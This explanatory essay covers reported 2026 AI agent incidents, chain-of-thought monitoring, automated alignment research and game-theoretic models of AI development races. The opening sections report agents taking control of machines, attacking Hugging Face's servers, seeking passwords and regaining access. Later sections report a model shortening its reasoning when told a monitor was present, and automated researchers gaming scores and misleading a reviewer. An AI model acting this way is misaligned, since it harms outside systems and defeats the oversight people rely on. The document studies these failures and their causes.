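OpenAI's review of the research model's training suggests that the behavior was part of a longer pattern. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine it was working on and changed the time anyway, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing and cheating in general increased during a training run.

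The attack is also a partial test of instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals will seek the same useful things. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 66 showed an interest in passwords or shared computing resources beyond what their own task needed. But they did not put their own survival first. Some agents, including one that wrote "Sacrifice rational," volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their chances or end their run, because the results would help the others. This eases the worry about a survival instinct, but a group of copies could still resist shutdown even if no copy cared about itself.

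Other people think the test was badly designed. OpenAI told its models to hack, removed safeguards, set impossible tasks and let some agents run for days, using a model it had trained to be persistent and cooperative. OpenAI calls the result a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

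Some agents observed limits. One asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access, and the first dropped the idea. One agent called the attack malicious and refused to take part. OpenAI also reports that when it reran the test with the instructions and software it gives its customers, models attacked outside systems less than a hundredth as often. The agents did not keep access to Hugging Face's systems.

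The claim that the agents gained no lasting foothold is more accurate for Hugging Face than for OpenAI, where agents regained access six days after the attack had ended. But OpenAI could still switch the models off, so people had not lost control in the sense used here.

The faulty test explains why the agents started looking for ways around their tasks, but not why so few stopped when that meant going through another company's servers. Ordinary work is full of impossible tasks, such as a request to summarize a deleted file, and OpenAI admits it can't ensure that every problem in a large training run is solvable. Its hundredfold improvement is encouraging, but the figure is preliminary and comes from a test the company designed after the event. Instructions to stay within bounds also protect people only as long as the model follows them.

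The agents were trying to pass a test, so the evidence favors the milder account of their motives. This does little to weaken the case for worry, because the argument that nobody could contain a superhuman system doesn't depend on the system being malicious.

Some of this evidence is weak. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could redact what they wrote. They did not examine whether the agents would have done worse under other circumstances. The transcripts were too long to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyze them. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

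### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic's models also left their tests. In July the company disclosed that they had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest of them in April, and that harmful software from one model had run on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. OpenAI's agents also probed American government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have built improvised message boards too.

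Most of these incidents also began with a mistake by the people running the test. The more often such mistakes happen, the less reasonable it is to treat each one as an exception. A control method that works only if nobody misconfigures anything will fail regularly in a large company.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran an early version of GPT-6 Astra, without OpenAI's cybersecurity filters, in a fully simulated network. The Next Web reported that in 29.2% of runs the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

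This seems to contradict OpenAI's safety overview for Astra, which says that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings could be true, because the tests cover different situations and AISI counted completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as inclination. If one model tries an attack in 40% of runs and succeeds in a sixth of those, it completes the attack in about 7% of runs. If its successor tries in only 30% but nearly always succeeds, it completes the attack in almost 30%. Better-behaved models could therefore do more damage if their skill grows faster than their behavior improves.

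Teams of agents may also need separate tests. A study summarized on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. Testing agents only one at a time could miss this difference.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other models can read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. Most of what anyone knows about the agents' motives in July comes from their chains of thought, because the agents wrote openly there about deceiving the scorer.

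OpenAI has since made this kind of monitoring one of its main safeguards. When software flags worrying reasoning, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. It expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

However, monitoring a model's reasoning is becoming less reliable. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Gizmodo reports that in one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it write disproportionately short reasoning.

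OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and it thinks the danger may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Most of its evidence comes from tests in which Astra was instructed to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra could do rather than what it usually does. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes models that may be getting both safer and harder to monitor.

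The second trend makes the first harder to confirm. If monitors catch 90% of an older model's violations but only 50% of a newer one's, and both models misbehave equally often, the newer one will appear to commit 44% fewer violations. Developers can avoid this error by checking what a model does instead of what it writes, but then they learn about a plan only after the model has begun to carry it out.

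Astra's design has added to the concern because it reportedly uses a "looped" network, which passes its intermediate results through the same layers several times and can do more of its work before it writes anything down. Several safety researchers told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

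### Using AI to align AI

If people can't judge a system's work alone, they will need other AI systems to help them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls the problem of aligning models smarter than people "scalable oversight". Researchers can already study a small version of this problem, in which a weak model stands in for people and supervises the training of a stronger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this smaller problem to AI agents, which outperformed human researchers.

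Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tried something broader. They chose ten common failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and "reward hacking", which means getting a good score without doing what the user wanted. Each trial worked as follows:

1. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, read a survey of earlier research on one failure.
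2. Each agent proposed a way to train the failure out of a small open model, and wrote a short paper on the method before seeing any result.
3. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. Separate software scored the result on three to five tests, and rejected it if the model had become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
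6. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed. If a model was honest in 50% of cases and training raised this to 91%, the method closed 82% of the gap. They combined the results from the tests with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on any one test scored zero overall.

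The agents reduced all ten failures. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for flattery) and 96% (for reward hacking). These methods also improved the models' scores on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The conditions favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In another experiment, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

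#### What the study leaves open

In this case, somebody could check the handovers from one AI to the next, which Aguirre's fern analogy assumed nobody could do. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

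But the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is less than two months of progress at the recent rate of about 14 points a year. The trial therefore provides little evidence about a supervisor that is far less capable than the model it oversees.

The agents succeeded because the failures were easy to measure. Aleksandr Bowkis and other researchers argue that automated alignment work is most dangerous where no test can measure failures, because then only fallible people can catch its mistakes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are too new or too rare to have a test, and that others may appear only when agents work for days. The Hugging Face attack was of the second kind. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, which is where the study had its greatest success, but a short test of a small model is very different from 1,200 agents working together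 for five days.

The automated researchers also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reports came from these attempts. However, the monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may share their blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

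### What would show that control carries over

A convincing experiment would need a system much more capable than its supervisor. Researchers could choose a method using weak models, publish a prediction of how often it will fail on stronger ones, and then test it on those without adjusting it. If the predictions held for several generations of models while the gap in capability widened, people would have some reason to trust them for the next. If failures rose with the gap, researchers would at least learn how large a gap the method can handle.

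Safeguards also have to hold against a model that is trying to defeat them. Anthropic's newest security model rarely left its weak sandbox, mostly because it rarely tried. The evidence would be stronger if a developer trained a very capable model to escape, gave it weeks to do so, and found that it failed and that staff noticed every attempt. In July 2026, agents escaped although nobody had told them to, and an outside company raised the alarm.

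Nobody had a benchmark for what those agents did, so tests for known faults are not enough. One team could train a fault into a model and ask a second team of auditors to find it without telling them what it was. If the auditors found most such faults, including ones the model had learned to hide, they would have better grounds for trusting a model in which they found nothing.

Ruling out rare failures takes far more tests than most people expect. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, because a model with that rate has a 5% chance of passing them all. A company that ran a million tasks a day with such a model could see 3,000 daily failures. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and the newest models increasingly suspect when they are being tested.

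Incidents can also provide evidence if someone investigates them fully. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside researchers to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehavior and whether the developer's remedies address the cause, which could take weeks or months. Outsiders could also check whether OpenAI's remedies work by testing its later models, which should stop and report when a task is impossible, even if they have days to work on it and other agents are urging them to continue.

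No test of a system too weak to take over can prove how a stronger one will behave. Predictions from such tests are safest when the next system is only slightly more capable than the last one people studied thoroughly, and they become less reliable with each generation that people don't study thoroughly.

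## How a race changes the risks that developers take

Studying each new system thoroughly takes time, and a developer that takes the time may lose to one that doesn't. A race should therefore make developers less careful, but how much less depends on how far ahead the leader is, what the competitors know about one another and how badly each wants to win. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of these effects. The models show which assumptions lead to which conclusions, but they can't give the real chance of a disaster because their inputs are guesses.

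### The size of the lead and the number of teams

Many later models build on the one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, proposed. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

1. Each team has a capability, *c*, which it can't change.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
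4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*. The letter *e* stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows the capabilities of all the others, and that the best team leads the next by *D*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If it chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *D*. Winning that way would be worth slightly less than *s* − *D* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

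*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

So the leader sets its safety at *D*/*e*, or at 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.5, which leaves a 50% risk of disaster. The second team would need a safety level below 0.2 to win, so winning would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the second team has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win with a level just under 0.3. Winning would then be worth almost 0.3 to it, compared with 0.24 for losing, so it would overtake. With a lead of 0.6, the leader could be completely safe and still win.

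The second team never wins in this example, but the leader has to take risks because it could. The closer the race, the more safety the leader must give up to stay ahead. This is discouraging because the industry's leading companies are a few months apart.

More teams usually make the race closer. Suppose each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The average gap between the best and second-best of *n* teams is then 1/(*n* + 1). If enmity is 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so the average risk of disaster is 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), or *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Armstrong and colleagues' general formula gives the same results.

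These percentages are high partly because cutting corners helps so much in the example. Dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead, capability matters more, and the risk with two teams falls to 42%.

The model also assumes that any team could make its AI completely safe by working more slowly. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that much safety research consists of testing existing systems, so a race leaves less time for that research at each level of capability. Even a developer that wants to make its AI safe might therefore not know how to do so during a race.

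### What the teams know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the risk is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They also worked out the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these results for two teams:

| Enmity | Range of capabilities | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
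| 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

If a team doesn't know its position in the race, a small cut in safety only slightly improves its chance of winning. For a team that knows it is just behind, the same cut would win the race for certain. The leader can see this and has to cut its own safety first. When the gap is large, knowing about it helps, because the leader can take more precautions and still win, but in this model that benefit is smaller than the harm from knowing about the gap when the race is close.

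A team that knows only its own capability gambles if it is weak. In the last row, where skill matters little, every team counts as weak, so even the winner gambles. Telling the teams each other's capabilities would make that race safer. When skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

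### When companies can watch and respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a conclusion about secrecy that seems to contradict this one. In its model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a constant fraction *g* of full speed. There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

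A company's profit rises with its own capability, at a rate α, and falls with its rival's, at a lower rate β. If the risk above the threshold is constant, there are two cutoffs:

- If the risk is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies race. This is the extra growth in profit that each gets when both race instead of both keeping to the safe pace.
- If the risk is above (1 − *g*)α, racing by both at all times can't last. This is the growth a leader gives up by slowing down alone, and avoiding the risk is worth more to it.
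- Between the two cutoffs, either racing or a safe pace can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

Suppose a year at full speed raises a company's own profit at a rate of 30% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20%, and safety advances at half of full speed. The cutoffs are then a 5% and a 15% risk of disaster per year. Two companies that care only about profit would race at a yearly risk of 4%, a level most people would consider appalling.

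In the middle range, the companies can keep each other to the safe pace if each threatens to race forever once the other does, and otherwise stays at the safe pace. But the threat works only if each company can tell when the other is racing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a period during which new models stay hidden inside the company that built them. In the example, a company that secretly races for six months is three months of full-speed work ahead when its rival finds out, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

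The arrangement can withstand more secrecy when the risk is higher. If the companies also discount future profits by 20% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that a safe pace can last at a 6% yearly risk only if models stay hidden for no more than about eight months. At a 10% risk, the limit is about four years. Below the lower cutoff, a safe pace can't last even with full openness, and above the upper cutoff, it can last with any amount of secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators report on their unreleased models. Openness would still not guarantee a safe pace, because two companies that expect each other to race will race even with perfect information.

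The two models give different results about information mainly because Armstrong's teams choose only once. A team that learns about a rival's position can use this only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep choosing, so each can respond to what the other has done. They also earn money while they keep to the safe pace and stand to lose it if the agreement fails, whereas Armstrong's teams compete for a prize that one of them will win at the end.

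Both results could be true of the real industry. A company may be tempted to cut corners if it knows that a rival is only slightly ahead, but knowing that the rival has kept a promise may help the company keep its own. An evaluator could try to get the benefit without the harm by reporting whether a company has kept to an agreed pace but not how its models rank.

Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that a hidden system creates no risk until its release. That assumption is doubtful after 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Secret racing may be more dangerous than the model implies, though that would also give a company another reason not to start.

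### Whether a larger catastrophe would stop the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that people would keep racing however bad the possible disaster was. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy gets almost the whole benefit, but a disaster would hurt both equally.

In a simplified case, AGI is worth 100 to whichever of two players deploys it first and nothing to the other, and the first deployment has a 20% chance of causing a disaster worth −1,000 to each. A player who goes first can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. A player who waits while the other goes first can expect −200. Going first is better by 80, although both players would be better off if neither deployed AGI.

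If the disaster causes a loss of 10,000, the figures are −1,920 and −2,000. The difference is still 80, because the disaster lowers both figures by the same amount. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the disaster gets worse, because more deployments have a negative expected payoff while the incentive to go first stays the same.

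The harm from a disaster cancels out only if the other player is sure to deploy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival will hold back if the first player does. Waiting then has an expected value of −100, compared with −120 for deploying. With the larger disaster, waiting gives −1,000 and deploying gives −1,920, so a worse disaster makes restraint much more attractive. Tan replies that the race has already begun, so each player should expect the other to continue. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players choose before the race starts and can settle on restraint if the harm from a disaster would exceed the first mover's potential gain.

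Tan also predicts that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", won't slow anyone down, because the winner would still take everything. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack are slight evidence against this prediction, though they were short.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Tan's. In their model, two states each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. Racing carries a 15% chance of a catastrophe that would ruin both, and pausing carries none. Each state's best choice depends on the gap in capability between them, how much better it is to win than to lose, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence.

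Suppose two equal states have both paused, and each has an even chance of eventually winning. If winning safely is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing, the pause is worth 0.5 to each. If a state that broke the pause were certain to win but had a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, breaking it would be worth 0.85 minus 15% of the harm from a catastrophe. Breaking the pause is therefore worse than keeping it if that harm is more than about 2.3 times the value of a safe win. A government that took extinction seriously would judge the harm to be far greater than that.

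Roussel and colleagues find four kinds of outcome in their full model. If both states fear a catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear it somewhat less, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. If they fear it even less and are nearly level, both race. In the fourth outcome, the leading state pauses and the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

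The disagreement with Tan is about whether one state's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. Restraint changes nothing if the rival is certain to race and win, but it reduces the risk if the rival might respond to it or if a careful leader might still win. In those cases, the size of the catastrophe matters again.

The model's definition of pausing weakens the case for a pause. A state that pauses can still win the race, and does so with no risk. Pausing here means running a slow but perfectly safe project, which nobody yet knows how to do. Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more likely because fear of AI is growing, and cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But the model is about what governments fear, and the American government has mostly argued for speed. One of the paper's coauthors is Aguirre,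 whose organization campaigns for a halt.

### More companies and the pull of the contest

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study what happens when more companies divide the same industry. Each company makes a single, permanent choice between speed and safety, as Armstrong's teams do. According to Gan's summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources toward speed. The assumption of a fixed pool limits how far this result applies, because a new AI company usually brings new money and chips, which could go toward more safety work as well as more speed. Because the companies choose only once, the model also leaves out the threats and promises that make a safe pace possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

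Gan's own model tries to separate two reasons why companies move too fast. The first is that a company that finishes earlier has a better chance at the commercial prize. The second is that a company's speed endangers everyone, but the company counts only the danger to itself. With three companies, each counts about a third of the harm it might do to the industry.

In the model, three companies choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They start with AI that can automate the engineering work of AI research and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Extra time reduces the danger because it allows more safety research. When the companies race, the process takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If they all followed the rule that served their joint interest, it would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe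 would be about 4%.

Spending more on safety without slowing down helps much less than a common rule to slow down. If every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research, instead of the 5% that Gan assumes, the chance of catastrophe in the race would fall only from 75% to about 54%. A company that slows down alone also achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals only partly match the slowdown. A voluntary accord with safety audits but no limit on speed, like the one signed at the White House, doesn't slow the race in the model at all.

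Gan attributes most of the excess speed to the contest. The contest accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the two causes can be removed. That share falls to 44% if racing carries only a 25% chance of catastrophe.

These shares depend on how Gan set up the calculation. A company that ignored the contest would refuse a month's delay only if the delay reduced cumulative risk by less than 0.75 points. At the assumed racing speed, another month would reduce it by 8.3 points, so something else must be making the companies hurry. Gan makes the contest strong enough to explain the difference. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for companies to race at that speed, but it is not independent evidence that the contest is that strong. The 75% figure and the 18 months come from an example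 by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements.

In Gan's model, each company races harder as more companies join, because each takes into account a smaller part of the shared danger. If every company had to publish its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each company's work would advance the whole industry as much as itself. All of them would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan concedes that real publication falls well short of this because it is late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read it too.

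### If there is no single prize

Several of these models assume that one competitor wins something the others can't have. This assumption is reasonable if a small lead can grow into a decisive strategic advantage, but much less reasonable if rivals stay close or general ability comes from many systems.

In Armstrong's model, a prize that everyone can share means low enmity, and at an enmity of 0 every team chooses complete safety. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use this to study a proposal that AI companies promise to give away much of any enormous profit. The risk was 50% in the race with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6. If the winner had to give half its profits to causes that all the companies valued as much as their own success, the effective enmity would fall to 0.3, and the leader could be completely safe. If the companies thought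 less of the causes, and rated the donations 40% of the way from their own success to a disaster, the risk would be 20%.

Bova and colleagues note that a winner might become powerful enough to ignore its promise about profits. Such a promise would also do little about military power, which may be what governments want most.

Sharing would have a similar effect on the other races for a prize:

- In the simplified version of Tan's race, going first would bring no advantage if both players received equal shares. Tan recommends prize-sharing for this reason, together with legal liability for unsafe deployment.
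- In the simplified moratorium, if losing were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, states would keep the pause once a catastrophe cost about 1.3 times a win, down from 2.3. If losing were as good as winning, nobody would have a reason to race.
- In Gan's model, the contest would disappear, and the risk would fall from 75% to about 11% or less. Some excess speed would remain, because each company would still count only part of the danger.
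- Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues attribute the sacrifice of safety to the reward for finishing first, so the shift toward speed should weaken too, but how far would depend on what the companies still gained from being early.

In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, two companies race even though neither can win outright, and both keep earning until a disaster happens. They race because a more capable AI model always earns more and takes customers from the rival. So even if nobody can gain an overwhelming lead, ordinary commercial competition could keep companies moving faster than is safe, as long as the risk looks small to them.

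### Experiments with people and language models

In the models, competitors calculate their best moves, but real people may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people recruited online acted as AI companies in two-player races.

In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points in the round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was further ahead won 100 points, or the players split them if they were level. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen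 unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe development could expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 7 if it was 90%. Players in the most dangerous races therefore had a strong shared interest in choosing safe development.

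Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. People's general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured with a choice between gambles, didn't predict how they would play either. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which did behave differently, but the paper is inconsistent about whether that group took more risks or fewer.

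The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people and found that players often responded to their rival's last move. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, a player's odds of doing the same were about 2.4 times as high, which would, for example, raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The link was weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, where it narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

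The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to take risks, has less support. When both players in a pair had just played safely, being one step further ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, a result that was barely statistically significant. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. In a simpler version of the analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development.

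The experiment supports the idea that carelessness can spread from one competitor to another. Fudenberg and Koh's threats depend on this kind of response. The experiment provides little evidence about disasters that would hurt everyone, because a setback in the game hurt only the winner. A chief executive with a board and a safety team might also behave differently from a stranger playing a short game online.

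Fernández Domingos and Han later joined a team that tested seven language models on the same game, in races of two to five players (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). The team first used 41 questions to check whether a model understood the game. Models could often state the rules correctly and still lose track of who was ahead or miscalculate what a choice would earn. Relabeling the choices without changing the game could change how a model played.

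Models that chose unsafe development about equally often could react quite differently to a rival's moves or to falling behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect across models. People's play was more varied than that of individual models, which tended toward extreme strategies. Language models are therefore poor substitutes for people in studies of racing, at least until researchers can show that a model understands the game it is playing.

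### One Western project or several

If more competitors mean more danger, governments could try to reduce their number. In 2024 a commission that advises the United States Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note from the nonprofit Forethought, examines the idea of merging the West's efforts.

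A merger would end the race between Western companies, but Forethought doubts this would help as much as it seems, because regulation could also slow that race and teams inside a single project might still compete. The merger would also end any "race to the top" on safety, in which rivals look for faults in one another's systems and publish research to appear responsible.

Combining all the West's chips into one project might widen the American lead over China and leave more time for caution later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a large government program might be slow and bureaucratic. A government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would also find it hard to stop at the critical moment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that China does not yet seem determined to race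 to superintelligence. If so, an American crash program could provoke China into racing.

Armstrong's model shows how a merger could increase the risk of disaster. Suppose three Western companies are racing a Chinese one, with an enmity of 0.5. Each company's capability is between 0 and 1, and everyone knows all four values. The average risk of disaster is 61%. If the three Western companies merge and nothing else changes, the risk falls. But if the merger turns a commercial race into a struggle between two governments, and enmity rises to 1, the risk rises to 67%. The example leaves out any extra lead the merged project gained by pooling its chips. Such a lead would reduce the risk.

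A single project might be easier to protect from thieves, since it would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to do it. It would also be a more valuable target, and China might try harder and sooner to steal its models. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China.

Forethought is most worried about concentrated power. Competing companies have to sell their best systems to the public, so many people gain from them. A single project could keep its best systems to itself. It would probably work closely with the government, and few outsiders would have the expertise to notice if someone had secretly trained its models to serve a small group. These conditions would make it easier to stage a coup and perhaps to establish a permanent dictatorship.

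Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good for this reason, but it stresses that this is very uncertain. Someone who thinks racing companies will almost certainly lose control of AI might accept a dangerous concentration of power to prevent that. If AI is likely to remain controllable, there is more reason to worry about the people controlling it.

Forethought would rather improve whichever arrangement comes about than push for a merger. A single project could, for example, let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could limit its right to lobby or to buy media companies. But these rules would last only as long as the government kept them, whereas competitors restrain one another because each needs to survive. By the time the government wanted to drop the rules, the project might be too powerful for anyone to object.
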